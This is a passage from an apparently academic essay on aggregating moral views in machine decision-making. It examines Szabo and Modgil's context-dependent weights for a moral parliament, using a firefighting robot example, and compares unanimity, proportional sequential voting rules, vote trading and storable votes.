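The last row is particularly awkward for Szabo and Modgil's example because subtracting 3 from the two-level scores turns 4 and 3 into 1 and 0, which are act utilitarianism's scores. On an interval scale, the two views therefore evaluate these rooms identically. FROBO overrules them only because one set of scores starts three points higher.

Szabo and Modgil could reply that the three-point difference is real, since obeying the rule matters in two-level utilitarianism in a way that it does not in act utilitarianism. But that would explain a high score only for the right-hand room. On both views, the score for going left depends on its consequences, so it is unclear why one score should be 1 and the other 4.

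The views therefore need a common zero point as well as a common unit, and an engineer might assign zero to entering neither room. That would give a definite answer, but the answer might still go against a unanimous parliament. If entering neither room is as bad as going right according to act utilitarianism, and three points worse according to two-level utilitarianism, the scores are the same as the original ones and FROBO still goes right.

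She could instead assign zero to each view's worst available option. With only two rooms, both views would then give the right-hand room 0, and the left-hand room would win whatever the weights. But suppose someone adds a third room that act utilitarianism scores the same as the right-hand room and two-level utilitarianism scores three points lower. The original scores return, and FROBO goes right because of a room that neither view favours.

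### Unanimity in a bargaining parliament

Weighted Nash bargaining doesn't need a common zero point, because it uses each view's gain over the disagreement point. Adding 10 to all of a view's scores also adds 10 to its score for the disagreement point, so its gains stay the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore assume no privileged zero point for any theory.

With a single set of exponents, Nash bargaining also respects unanimity. If every view prefers *b* to *a*, every view gains more from *b*. Raising the gains to positive powers preserves their order, so *b* has the larger product, even when some view gains nothing from *a* and *a*'s product is zero. If *a* passes the rule that excludes options below the disagreement point, so does *b*. This holds for any positive exponents and any disagreement point.

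Using different exponents for each option removes that protection. Suppose the disagreement point scores −0.5 under act utilitarianism and 0 under two-level utilitarianism. Going left brings gains of 1.5 and 4 respectively, and going right brings gains of 0.5 and 3. If both rooms use exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, left wins by 2.22 to 1.02. If both use 0.13 and 0.87, left wins by 3.52 to 2.37. But if each room has its own exponents, as in Szabo and Modgil's example, with 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, then right wins by 2.37 to 2.22.

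### A different parliament for each option

In a parliament, the weights are seats, so FROBO would need a separate assembly for each room. The left-hand room's assembly would have 60 act utilitarians and 40 two-level utilitarians, and the right-hand room's would have 13 and 87. If either assembly voted on which room to enter, every delegate would choose left. FROBO goes right only because each assembly scores one room without comparing it to the other.

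A research funder can sensibly send each grant application to a separate panel of specialists in its field, because nobody is competent to judge all of them. The funder then has to assume that the panels mark to the same standard. But if every specialist had read two applications and preferred the same one, it would be strange to fund the other because its panel had given it a higher mark.

The two assemblies could instead represent the people each option affects, such as the country's diabetics for the left-hand room and the patient's family for the right-hand one. This would explain why the seats differ, but not why FROBO should go right if everyone in both groups held a view that favoured going left.

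A better reason to overrule the two views is that they may agree because of a shared mistake. The left-hand room scores higher on both because of the same hurried forecast about the blockade. If a more careful forecast took two points off that room's score on each view, act utilitarianism would score left at −1 and right at 0, and two-level utilitarianism would score left at 2 and right at 3. The right-hand room would then score higher on both views, and so also under MEC with any single set of weights.

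The direct remedy is to correct the scores, as it is for a bias in one view's forecast. That would change the views' preferences rather than overrule them. Szabo and Modgil's adjustment instead leaves the faulty forecast in the scores and changes whose scores count for each room.

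## Does each moral view still get its fair share over many decisions?

With context-dependent weights, a moral view can lose most of its influence in the long run, even if each decision respects unanimity. Suppose utilitarianism starts with 60% of the seats, and context reduces that share in half of all decisions. Szabo and Modgil's formulas don't give the lost seats back in the other half. Whether utilitarians can complain depends on whether they were entitled to a share of the decision-maker's resources, of the chances in each decision, or of the decisions themselves.

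### Shares of money, chances and decisions

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend Proportionality, the principle that someone with *x*% credence in a moral theory should use *x*% of her resources as that theory recommends. Their main example is Torn Up, in which Jane is giving away her fortune. Under one theory, she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and under another, she should fund soup kitchens in her home town. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences.

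MEC would have her give everything to one cause. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the deworming theory and 40% in the soup-kitchen theory, and each theory rates a dollar for its own cause five times as highly as a dollar for the other. If *d*% of her money goes to deworming, the donation scores 5*d* + (100 − *d*) = 100 + 4*d* on the deworming theory and *d* + 5(100 − *d*) = 500 − 4*d* on the soup-kitchen theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is

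0.6 × (100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*.

Each extra percentage point for deworming raises the total, so MEC sets *d* to 100, which scores 340, compared with 308 for a 60:40 split. If Jane's credence in the deworming theory is *p*, each point adds 8*p* − 4, so she would give everything to deworming at 51% credence and everything to soup kitchens at 49%.

MEC can recommend splitting a donation if the first dollars given to a cause do more good than later ones. But Plant (2022) points out in *Wheeling and dealing* that this is a reason to split even for someone certain of a single theory. It doesn't explain why being unsure which theory is right should lead a donor to split. Large donors do split for that reason. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which called its policy "worldview diversification". The practice shows that the intuition in favor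 of splitting is common among such donors, though not that it is correct.

The weighted lotteries of the moral marketplace divide chances of winning among the views, instead of money. This is fair on average, but a view with 10% of the weight, which would win two decisions in twenty on average, has a 12% chance of winning none. If the decision-maker skips the draw and takes the likelier option, as in Bostrom's version, a view with 60% of the weight wins every decision on which the delegates can't compromise.

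A stronger requirement is that each view gets its share of the decisions. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out that under ordinary voting, a fixed bloc of 51% of voters can win every decision. They want rules that ensure, for example, that if a fifth of a university department works on one topic, that group can choose at least one of every five new colleagues. They list the moral parliament as one possible use of such rules.

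With fixed weights, all three standards set a view's fair share equal to its weight. A view with a weight of 0.6 should direct 60% of the money, have a 60% chance in each lottery, or win 60 of every 100 decisions. If weights depend on context, someone has to specify whether the view's fair share is its base weight, its weight in each decision, or some average.

### What the weights should average to

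If context worked as evidence about which moral view is correct, probability theory would settle the average. A person's present credence in a view *t* must equal the average of the credences she would have after learning which context *k* she is in:

*c*(*t*) = Σ P(*k*) × *c*(*t*, given *k*), summed over all contexts *k*.

Someone who expects to become less confident in a moral view on average already has a reason to be less confident in it now. So any context that lowers a view's weight has to be balanced by others that raise it.

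Szabo and Modgil's product rule need not meet this condition. In the burning hospital, it cuts utilitarianism's weight for the left-hand room from 0.6 to 0.13, because FROBO's forecast is hurried. Suppose that FROBO applies the lower weight to the whole decision, that half of its decisions are hurried, and that the base weights apply in the rest. Utilitarianism's average weight is then

0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.37.

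Deontology, which began with a weight of 0.4, averages 0.63. Raising utilitarianism's weight in the calm decisions could not make up for this, because it would have to be 1.07, and a weight cannot exceed 1. If hurry were evidence strong enough to lower the credence in utilitarianism from 0.6 to 0.13, it could occur in at most 46% of decisions.

The average falls because a view gains weight only when a rival loses it. If FROBO's other decisions were novel instead of calm, and novelty gave deontology's rules a feature of 0.1, utilitarianism's weight in those decisions would rise to 0.94, bringing its average to 0.53. That is still below 0.6, although the two views suffer equal penalties equally often. The average would be 0.6 only if 42% of the decisions were hurried and 58% were novel.

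FROBO doesn't break any law of probability, because hurry isn't evidence about ethics. The averaging condition could still be a reasonable standard of fairness, but it probably isn't if a weight stands for one person's confidence. When hurried forecasts are no better than coin tosses, utilitarian delegates lose nothing by giving up their seats, so nobody owes them anything in return.

The case for the condition is stronger if the weights are headcounts. Suppose FROBO's hurried forecasts still identify the better room three times in four. Influence over a hurried decision is then worth half as much to utilitarians as it would be with perfect forecasts, so they still lose something when their weight is reduced in those decisions. An engineer could compensate them by raising their weight in the other decisions. If a quarter of the decisions were hurried, a weight of 0.76 in the rest would restore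 their average to 0.6. But deontologists could object that they would then lose influence in calm decisions, where nothing is wrong with their verdicts. The condition is therefore better as a default than as a strict rule, and someone who departs from it should be able to explain why to the citizens who lose influence.

Weights that change with who is affected come closer to meeting the condition. Suppose a machine serves a town of 10,000 people, 80% of whom are utilitarians, and a town of 30,000, 40% of whom are. Utilitarians make up half of the combined population. If the machine weights utilitarianism by its share of each town's population and makes three decisions in the larger town for every one in the smaller, utilitarianism's average weight is also one-half. If it makes equally many decisions in each town, the average is 0.6, but only because it makes more decisions per person in the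 smaller town.

### Losing the decisions that matter most

A view can keep its average weight and still lose most of what its supporters want. Suppose half of an AI's decisions are routine and half are emergencies. Utilitarianism has a weight of 0.9 in routine decisions and 0.3 in emergencies, which averages 0.6. By its own scores, 9 points are at stake in each emergency and 1 point in each routine decision. If the parliament votes by majority and the other views always vote against utilitarianism, it wins half of the decisions but only a tenth of the points.

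A lottery reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. The table shows the share of its available points that each view can expect if a lottery settles every decision. It assumes that deontology has 9 points at stake in each routine decision, where promises and privacy come up, and 1 point in each emergency, the reverse of utilitarianism's stakes.

| Utilitarian weight, routine | Utilitarian weight, emergencies | Utilitarianism's share of its points | Deontology's share of its points |
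|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 36% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 84% | 64% |

Utilitarianism's average weight is 0.6 in every row, but both views do badly when each has little weight in the decisions where it has most at stake, and both do well when each has more weight there. A fairer test than the plain average would therefore multiply a view's weight in each decision by the points it has at stake there, add up the results and divide by the view's total stakes. This test needs no common scale between views, because it compares a view's stakes in one decision only with the same view's stakes in others.

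Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that someone facing a series of choices should, other things being equal, give priority in each one to the theories with most at stake, as in the last row. Szabo and Modgil's resource-bounds feature probably does the opposite, by giving utilitarianism a low weight when time is short. Machines are most likely to be short of time in emergencies, when the most lives are also likely to be at stake in a utilitarian calculation. A low weight may still be right if the forecasts are bad enough, but utilitarians lose much more from it than their average weight suggests.

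### Who draws the boundaries

Utilitarianism's average weight depends on which decisions the engineer counts as hurried. Suppose a tenth of FROBO's decisions allow less than ten seconds, and half allow less than a minute. Utilitarianism's average weight is 0.55 if she sets the cutoff at ten seconds and 0.37 if she sets it at a minute. She can move the cutoff without changing the base weights, which were set by a survey, or the value of 0.1 for hurried forecasts.

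Under majority voting, whoever defines the contexts can also give a minority view most of the decisions. Suppose there are ten equally common contexts and deontology's average weight is 0.4. If its weight is 0.51 in seven of them and about 0.14 in the other three, it wins 70% of the decisions. Politicians do the same when they redraw electoral districts so that their party wins many seats narrowly and loses a few heavily. In general, a view whose average weight *w* is below one-half can win any share of the decisions below 2*w*.

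The averaging condition would detect the change from ten seconds to a minute, because that change moves the average, but it would miss the redrawn contexts, because deontology's average weight there is exactly its base weight. Detecting the redrawn contexts requires counting the decisions each view wins, and preferably recording what was at stake in them. Szabo and Modgil's formulas don't prevent either manipulation, since the right choice of features can produce any weights.

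Officials could also manipulate the count. An official who expects to win a decision about a hospital's budget could split it into ten smaller decisions and report ten wins. Chandak and colleagues add that if a rule decides issues as they arise, the order in which someone presents them can change the results.

### Fairness when all the issues are known

Social choice theorists have studied how to share out a series of decisions, usually among people rather than moral views. In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) consider *n* people who face several issues at once and assign a value to each option. A person's proportional share is 1/*n* of the total value she would get if she decided every issue alone. No rule can always guarantee everyone this share, because if two people want opposite things and there is only one issue, one of them gets nothing.

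Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose three weaker standards:

- Under proportionality up to one issue, each person would reach her proportional share if a single issue changed in her favour.
- Her round robin share is what she would get if people took turns deciding an issue of their choice, she went last, and the others' decisions were worth nothing to her.
- Her pessimistic share is what she would get by deciding 1/*n* of the issues, rounded down, if these were the ones that mattered least to her.

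In one of their examples, two people, here called Ann and Ben, face eight issues. Ann gets 1 point for each issue that goes her way. Ben gets 1 point for each of the first four and nothing for the rest, so their proportional shares are 4 and 2. If Ann wins all eight issues, Ben gets nothing. This still meets his pessimistic share, which is zero because the four issues that matter least to him are worth nothing. A guarantee that only counts decisions can therefore be worthless to a view with a few strong concerns. The round robin standard rules this outcome out, because Ben's round robin share is 2. If Ben decides the first four issues and Ann the others, each gets 4 points.

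Taking turns meets all three standards, but people who each pick their own favourite can miss a compromise that everyone prefers. Choosing the outcome with the largest product of everyone's points, as in Nash bargaining, avoids this problem and achieves proportionality up to one issue, but it guarantees each person only 1/*n* of her round robin share.

All of these guarantees give each person an equal claim, so they don't fit a parliament with unequal weights. An engineer might represent weights of 0.6 and 0.4 by three utilitarians and two deontologists. But each of the five then has a proportional share of only one-fifth, and a single decision can satisfy all three utilitarians, so an outcome that let utilitarians decide only a fifth of the issues could meet the standard. The product rule for choosing outcomes gives a more proportional result than its guarantee requires. With ten equally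 important issues on which the two sides always disagree, it maximises *k*³ × (10 − *k*)², where *k* is the number of utilitarian wins. The maximum is at *k* = 6, which matches the utilitarians' weight of 0.6.

### Fairness as decisions arrive

A machine usually has to make one decision before it learns what the next will be. Martin Lackner introduced a model of this problem, called "perpetual voting", in 2020. As Chandak and colleagues describe it, he focused on fairness to individuals, for instance by requiring that every voter get at least one decision they approve of in any period of a certain length. That would stop a rule from ignoring a small moral view forever, but it wouldn't give larger views a larger share of the decisions.

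Chandak and colleagues study guarantees that grow with the size of a group. In each round, voters approve one or more options. A group agrees in a round if its members all approve at least one option in common. Under proportional justified representation (PJR), if a group with a fraction α of the voters agrees in *k* rounds, then at least α*k* decisions, rounded down, must each be approved by some member of the group. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that a single member approve that many decisions. Both have weak versions, which protect only groups that agree in every round.

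If a view's delegates always vote alike, PJR and EJR guarantee them the same representation. The difference matters for coalitions of related views. Suppose act utilitarians and rule utilitarians together hold half the seats, and each of eight rounds includes an option both groups accept. PJR would allow two decisions that only the act utilitarians approve and two that only the rule utilitarians approve, although a shared option could have satisfied both groups in all four rounds.

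Chandak and colleagues test three voting rules against these standards:

| Rule | What it needs to know in advance | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | PJR |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of rounds | Weak EJR |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Every vote in every round | EJR |

Sequential Phragmén, which adapts a nineteenth-century proposal for electing the Swedish parliament, takes past wins into account. Each decision creates a load of 1, which is spread over the delegates who approved the winning option. The rule chooses the option that keeps the largest load on any delegate as small as possible. Suppose three utilitarians and two deontologists disagree every time. In the first round, a win would put a load of 1/3 on each utilitarian or 1/2 on each deontologist, so the utilitarians win. A second utilitarian win would raise their loads to 2/3, so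 the deontologists win the next round. The utilitarians win the third round, by 2/3 to 1, and the fourth is a tie at 1. Whichever side wins the tie loses the fifth round, so the utilitarians win three rounds out of five.

The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter the same budget, and the supporters of a winning option share its cost. It can fail a group that agrees only in the early rounds, because its members may have money left but no longer want the same things. Proportional Approval Voting gives each voter's first satisfying decision a value of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and maximises the total. It needs all the votes in advance, so a robot that doesn't know where the next fire will be can't use it. Chandak and colleagues report that Elkind and colleagues proved in 2024 that no rule can guarantee EJR if it decides each round without knowing later votes.

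They also tested the rules on data from the Moral Machine experiment. They trained a model of moral preferences for each of 197 countries and had the models vote on 100 dilemmas chosen for disagreement. For comparison, they trained one combined model on equal numbers of answers from every country. It made the same choice as ordinary approval voting in 84% of the dilemmas, and both methods left the countries much less equally satisfied than the proportional rules did. Training on equal amounts of data from each country therefore did not give the countries equal influence. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary dilemmas, because the countries usually had similar preferences over randomly drawn options.

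### Keeping score when weights change

Chandak and colleagues assume the same voters in every round, with one equal vote each. If a view's seats change from round to round, no single fraction α describes its size, so PJR can't determine how much it deserves. Adding and removing delegates is also a problem for sequential Phragmén, because new delegates would start with no load, as if they had never won anything. In the March 2025 revision of their paper, Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting issues by importance as an extension, which would help with unequal stakes but not with changing seats. Szabo and Modgil (2026) allow weights to change but consider only one decision at a time.

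For two views that always disagree, the machine can handle changing weights by keeping a running balance for each view. Before each decision, it adds each view's current weight to that view's balance. The view with the larger balance wins, and the machine subtracts 1 from the winner's balance. The two balances always add up to 1 before the subtraction, so the winner's balance is at least one-half before it and at least minus one-half after it. The number of decisions a view has won therefore stays within one-half of the sum of its weights.

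With the ledger, each moral view wins whatever share of decisions the engineer enters. If half of FROBO's decisions are hurried and it credits utilitarianism with the adjusted weights, utilitarians win 36 or 37 of the first hundred decisions. If it credits the base weights, they win 60, but context then has no effect. As a compromise, FROBO could keep the total at 60 and use context only to choose which decisions utilitarians win. They would win all 50 calm decisions and 10 of the 50 hurried ones, so deontologists would never win a calm decision. If the hurried decisions are the ones with the most lives at stake, utilitarians would lose four-fifths of those while still receiving the 60% share set by the survey.

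## What happens to vote trading when weights change between decisions?

Even with a ledger, FROBO's utilitarians may lose most of the decisions where they have most at stake. If delegates could trade votes, the utilitarians could give up votes on calm decisions in exchange for votes on hurried ones. But delegates need to know how many votes they can offer, and context-dependent weights change that number from one decision to the next.

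### Jenny's two choices

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example Two Binary Choices, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours funding the work on extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing.

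Suppose each view has 10 points at stake in the choice it cares about more and 1 point in the other. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's own scores make the larger stake nineteen times the smaller, but round numbers are easier to follow.)

| What Jenny does | Utilitarian points | Common-sense points |
|---|---|---|
| Kills one, funds extinction work | 11 | 0 |
| Lets two die, funds extinction work | 10 | 10 |
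| Kills one, funds the homeless | 1 | 1 |
| Lets two die, funds the homeless | 0 | 11 |

If the parliament considers the choices separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each under Nash bargaining, so each view can expect 5.5 points. Delegates who consider both choices together can trade votes. The utilitarians vote against the killing, the common-sense delegates vote for the extinction work, and each view gets 10 points.

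*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes similar exchanges between people. Ord defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul cares most about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and both think the world is better for it. Ord says the best-known practical examples are vote trades, as when an independent senator who holds the balance of power supports several government bills in return for one policy she cares about.

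### Weights that replace a trade or defeat it

Now suppose context sets the weights and gives each view 60% of the seats in the choice it cares about less. If the parliament decides each choice by majority, the utilitarians win the vote on the killing and the common-sense delegates win the vote on the money. Jenny kills one person and funds the homeless, so each view gets 1 point, while a trade would have given each 10.

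If each view instead has 60% of the seats where it cares more, the majority votes produce the same result as the trade, and nobody has to bargain. A lottery shows the same pattern less starkly:

| Who has 60% of the seats in each choice | Majority vote | Lottery | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view with less at stake | 1 point each | 4.6 each | 10 each |
| The view with more at stake | 10 points each | 6.4 each | 10 each |

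An engineer could therefore replace trading with context-dependent weights, giving each view more seats where it has more at stake. Like the fairness test in the previous section, this needs no common scale. But if a delegate's seats increase with the stakes she declares, she gains by declaring high stakes in every choice. A delegate who trades has to give something up for each vote she gains. The engineer could impose a similar limit by measuring stakes against the average that each view declares, so that exaggerating all of them has no effect.

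The wrong weights can also prevent a trade. Suppose the utilitarians have 60% of the seats for the killing and 40% for the donation, so they need common-sense votes to fund the extinction work. If a change of context raises their share for the donation to 60%, they win both choices and have no reason to trade. Compared with the trade, they gain 1 point and common-sense morality loses 10.

Whether delegates should be free to trade votes depends on why the weights changed. If FROBO's utilitarians can use votes from calm decisions to buy back the seats they lose in a fire, their hurried forecast may still determine what FROBO does. The engineer would not need to take seats from a delegate who knew her forecast was worthless, because she would sell them, but FROBO's delegates may not know how bad their forecasts are.

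If the weights instead reflect who is affected, a trade may benefit one group of people and harm another. In the two towns from the previous section, utilitarians are a majority only in the smaller one. Their delegates might concede a decision there to win one in the larger town. The smaller town's majority would then lose a decision about their own town for the sake of people elsewhere. As utilitarians, they might approve of the deal, but anyone who thinks a town should decide its own affairs would object.

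### Promises about later votes

Jenny faces both choices at once, but a machine often has to make one decision before the next arises. Suppose the choice about killing comes first, and the utilitarians, who have a majority, offer to concede it in return for support on the donation. Let *r* be the probability that they will turn out to have a majority on the donation anyway. The deal costs them 1 point and gains them 10 points with probability 1 − *r*, so it is worth making if

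10 × (1 − *r*) > 1,

which means that *r* must be below 0.9. If the donation were worth only 2 points to them, *r* would have to be below 0.5. The closer the stakes, the more accurately the delegates have to forecast their future weights.

Ord discusses a similar problem, which he calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have become a vegetarian without the deal. This is harder to check than whether he is keeping to his diet, and Ord thinks contract law cannot help. A machine may have an advantage because a formula sets its weights, so it can calculate afterwards who would have won the donation without a deal. The delegates could agree that if the utilitarians would have won anyway, the common-sense delegates still owe them support on some later decision.

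Delegates who trade votes across decisions also need an exchange rate between votes now and votes later. With 100 seats split 60 to 40, the losing side needs 11 votes from the other side to win. If the split is 90 to 10, it needs 41. Under majority rule, getting fewer votes than that doesn't change the result, so swapping one vote now for one vote later may be a good deal in one context and a bad deal in another. Ord describes American websites that arranged vote swaps in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. In 2000, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Both wanted to keep George W. Bush out, and a vote for Gore was much more likely to help with that in a swing state.

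A lottery makes the exchange rate between votes less erratic, because each vote adds one percentage point to the chance of winning. A utilitarian who gives up one vote on the killing loses 0.01 expected points, and she gains 0.1 for each vote she receives on the later donation. She should accept anything more than a tenth of a donation vote in return, and a common-sense delegate should be willing to offer as many as ten donation votes for one vote on the killing.

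The promised votes may also be too few if the weights change. Suppose the common-sense delegates expect to hold 60 of the 100 seats in the donation vote and promise the utilitarians 15 votes, which would give them a majority of 55 to 45. If the context then changes the split to 80 to 20, the utilitarians would have only 35 votes, including the promised 15. The common-sense delegates could promise the outcome instead of a number of votes, but they couldn't deliver it if an opposing third view held 60 seats by then. If the machine enforced the promise anyway, the third view's delegates would lose the decision because of a deal they never agreed to.

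Delegates may also be tempted to break their promises. Once the common-sense delegates have prevented the killing, they could gain an eleventh point by voting for the homeless. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, an agent should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and her reputation would not suffer. Someone who thinks breaking promises is wrong is a more reliable partner. The deal is therefore safer if the utilitarians concede first, but the donation decision may come first.

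Newberry and Ord imagine a parliament that comes into being mid-session whenever a decision arises. It would have no record of earlier promises, so a machine would have to store the agreements and cast the promised votes. Sometimes delegates can avoid promises by settling immediately. In one of Ord's examples, two people have a single afternoon to work together on one of their projects. The person whose project they choose can compensate the other by redirecting some of her charitable donations. In a parliament, a view paid this way would keep the payment even if it later lost seats.

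### Saving votes

Delegates can also shift their influence between decisions without finding a trading partner. Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, proposed a scheme for committees that meet regularly, with the European Union in mind. Members may save a vote for a later meeting, so they can cast several on the issues they care about most. The side that casts more votes wins. Casella proves that the scheme brings gains on average when there are two voters. An earlier working paper, *Storable Votes*, suggests that gains are also typical if there are enough voters, their preferences are not too polarised, or enough meetings remain.

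Suppose each view in Jenny's parliament receives as many votes for each choice as it has seats, with 60 for the view that cares less about that choice and 40 for the other. If the killing comes first, the utilitarians can save all 60 of their votes and let the common-sense delegates win. The utilitarians then receive 40 more, which gives them 100 for the donation. Even if the common-sense delegates cast only one vote against the killing and save the other 39, the 60 they receive next bring them to 99, and they lose. Each view gets 10 points, as in the trade, without anyone making a promise.

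The utilitarians still need to forecast their future weight well. If context gives them only 10 votes for the donation and their opponents 90, their saved votes bring them to 70 and they lose both choices.

Saving votes can undermine context-dependent weights just as trading can. FROBO's utilitarians might save votes during calm decisions and spend them in a fire. The engineer could prevent this by discounting saved votes according to the decision in which delegates spend them. The product rule cuts utilitarianism's weight in the burning hospital from 0.6 to 0.13, so a saved vote might count there as about a fifth of a vote. Utilitarians would then have a reason to keep their saved votes for decisions where they can forecast better.

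Another version gives each member a fixed number of votes to use across a series of decisions. If utilitarianism has a base weight of 0.6, its delegates might get 120 votes for Jenny's two choices, while the delegates for common-sense morality get 80. The utilitarians can guarantee the extinction work by casting 81 votes for it. That leaves them 39 for the killing, which the common-sense delegates can prevent with 40. With 60% of the seats under ordinary majority voting, the utilitarians would have won both choices.

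They could try to win both here too. If they guess that their opponents will put all 80 votes on the killing, they can put 81 there and win the donation with the remaining 39. But if they guess wrong, they may lose the choice they care about most. According to *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, members should cast more votes the more strongly they feel, but the best strategies are otherwise hard to calculate. Even so, efficiency in the laboratory was very close to the theoretical prediction, according to *Storable votes*, a Columbia University page on the experiment. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) contrasts such schemes with perpetual voting rules, which don't require voters to plan when to use their votes.

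With a fixed budget, the weights don't have to depend on context, because the delegates decide where to concentrate their influence. But the delegates need some idea of how many decisions are coming and how important they will be.

### Narrow and grand decisions

Alternatively, the delegates could meet once, before any decision arises, and agree on what to do in every case. In Jenny's example, this makes the exact weights almost irrelevant. Let *p* be utilitarianism's weight, and suppose a failure to agree is worth 0 to both views. Start from the trade, which is worth 10 to each, and add a chance *t* of the utilitarians' favourite combination, which is worth 11 to them and 0 to the common-sense delegates. The logarithm of the Nash product is then

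*p* ln(10 + *t*) + (1 − *p*) ln(10 − 10*t*).

The slope at *t* = 0 is *p*/10 − (1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds 10/11. By symmetry, the delegates choose the trade for certain whenever *p* is between about 9% and 91%, so setting *p* at 0.4 or 0.6 would give the same result.

The drawback is the number of plans they have to consider. Two yes-or-no choices produce four plans, but 20 produce over a million and 30 over a billion, even before counting plans that depend on what the machine learns along the way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem for Nash bargaining, because its recommendations depend on whether Jenny treats her choices separately or together, and stopping anywhere short of a plan for her whole life seems arbitrary.

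MEC does not have this problem if every theory treats the choices as independent. Suppose the scores in Jenny's case are on a common scale. On the killing, common-sense morality's 10 points at a weight of 0.4 come to 4, which outweighs utilitarianism's 1 point at a weight of 0.6. On the donation, utilitarianism outweighs common-sense morality. MEC therefore reaches the same result as the trade by considering one choice at a time, whereas a parliament has to consider the two together.

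Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the size of a decision need not be arbitrary. On an approach they call decisionism, a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. Nobody can settle every detail of the rest of her life today, but almost anyone could choose among Jenny's four combinations. The parliament should therefore consider all four together, and it will choose the trade.

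This works for Jenny only if she knows that both choices are coming. If the donation arises unexpectedly a month after the killing, she could not have decided on both together, and she would be back to using coin tosses. Decisionism also makes the right choice depend on planning ability, so two machines with identical weights might act differently because one could plan further ahead.

It does, however, suggest a practical compromise for machines. Designers can choose a rule for a whole class of cases, even if they can't foresee each case. There are 1,024 ways to assign each of ten classes to one of two views, which a computer can easily compare. Delegates could bargain over these assignments in advance, and the designers could record the result as a table of context-dependent weights. The delegates would then have agreed to the weights, whereas Szabo and Modgil's formulas impose them from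 outside.

### When everyone trades and everyone loses

A deal that benefits two views can harm a third. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) shows that several such deals together can leave everyone worse off, including the traders.

Suppose views A, B and C each have a third of the seats and face six decisions by majority vote. A and B can trade votes on two of them. In the first, B and C would outvote A, though A has 3 points at stake and B has only 1. In the second, A and C would outvote B, though B has 3 points at stake and A has only 1. C has 3 points at stake in each. If A and B trade votes, each gains 3 points and loses 1, while C loses 6. A and C can make the same kind of trade on another two decisions, and B and C on the last two.

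| Trades | A's points | B's points | C's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A with B | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| A with B, A with C | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| All three pairs | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each trade gives the views that make it 2 more points each, whatever the others do, so no view benefits from refusing. But after all three trades, each view has 6 points, compared with 8 if none of them had traded.

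In *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, Koehler proves that vote trading requires the same pattern of preferences that produces majority cycles. The table contains such a cycle. For each row after the first, two of the three views prefer it to the row above, but all three prefer the first row to the last.

Riker and Brams conclude that occasional trading is probably beneficial but that systematic trading may produce the paradox. Ord acknowledges that a moral trade can make things worse in the view of people outside it, but he thinks the harm is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade enough. That may be true of trades like Victoria and Paul's, which involve their own money and meals. There is little reason to expect the same of votes, because everyone in the table trades and still loses.

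A single bargain among all three views would avoid this result, because the Nash formula never selects 6 points each when 8 each is available. Context-dependent weights could also protect the outsider, C. If C had more than half the seats in the two decisions that A and B wanted to trade, A and B could not win those decisions without C's votes.

### Threats and manufactured disputes

When weights change between decisions, delegates have a reason to delay negotiating until their view has more seats. Suppose Jenny's delegates are discussing both choices, and a lottery will settle each one if they fail to agree. With 60% of the seats, the utilitarians can expect 6.6 points without a deal, so they will accept a trade worth 10. With 95%, they can expect 10.45 and will demand more. Negotiating before anyone knows the context removes much of the incentive to wait.

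A delegate might also threaten to do something harmful unless the others make concessions to her. Kaczmarek and colleagues' marketplace limits such threats because its disagreement point stays the same even if a delegate threatens to waste her share.

Ord describes a subtler way to profit from trading. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord compares this to people taking more risks because they have insurance. He expects people to stop offering trades in any area where the offers clearly do more harm than good. This problem does not arise among the marketplace's imaginary delegates, because their preferences are stipulated to match their theories' rankings. A software delegate might learn to fake an objection, so designers would need to compare its negotiating positions with scores recorded beforehand.

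### Acts that are not for trade

In Jenny's trade, the common-sense delegates concede only the donation. If the utilitarians offered them every later decision in return for permitting the killing, delegates who regarded the prohibition on killing as absolute would have to refuse. Ord agrees that such constraints rule out trades in which the person herself would do something forbidden. He thinks many other trades remain possible, since none of his own examples requires anyone to violate a constraint.

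There may be fewer opportunities to trade within a parliament than between people. Ord imagines someone who believes that she must not lie, even to prevent suffering, but may persuade someone else to lie. Jenny's delegates do not have that option, because all their votes determine what Jenny herself does. If common-sense morality forbids her to kill, its delegates cannot arrange for someone else to do it instead.

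Delegates for a view with absolute prohibitions can still trade for votes, and may need to trade for many if context reduces their seats in the decisions where those prohibitions matter. Other delegates who know that the prohibitions are non-negotiable can demand a lot in return, perhaps concessions on every other issue.

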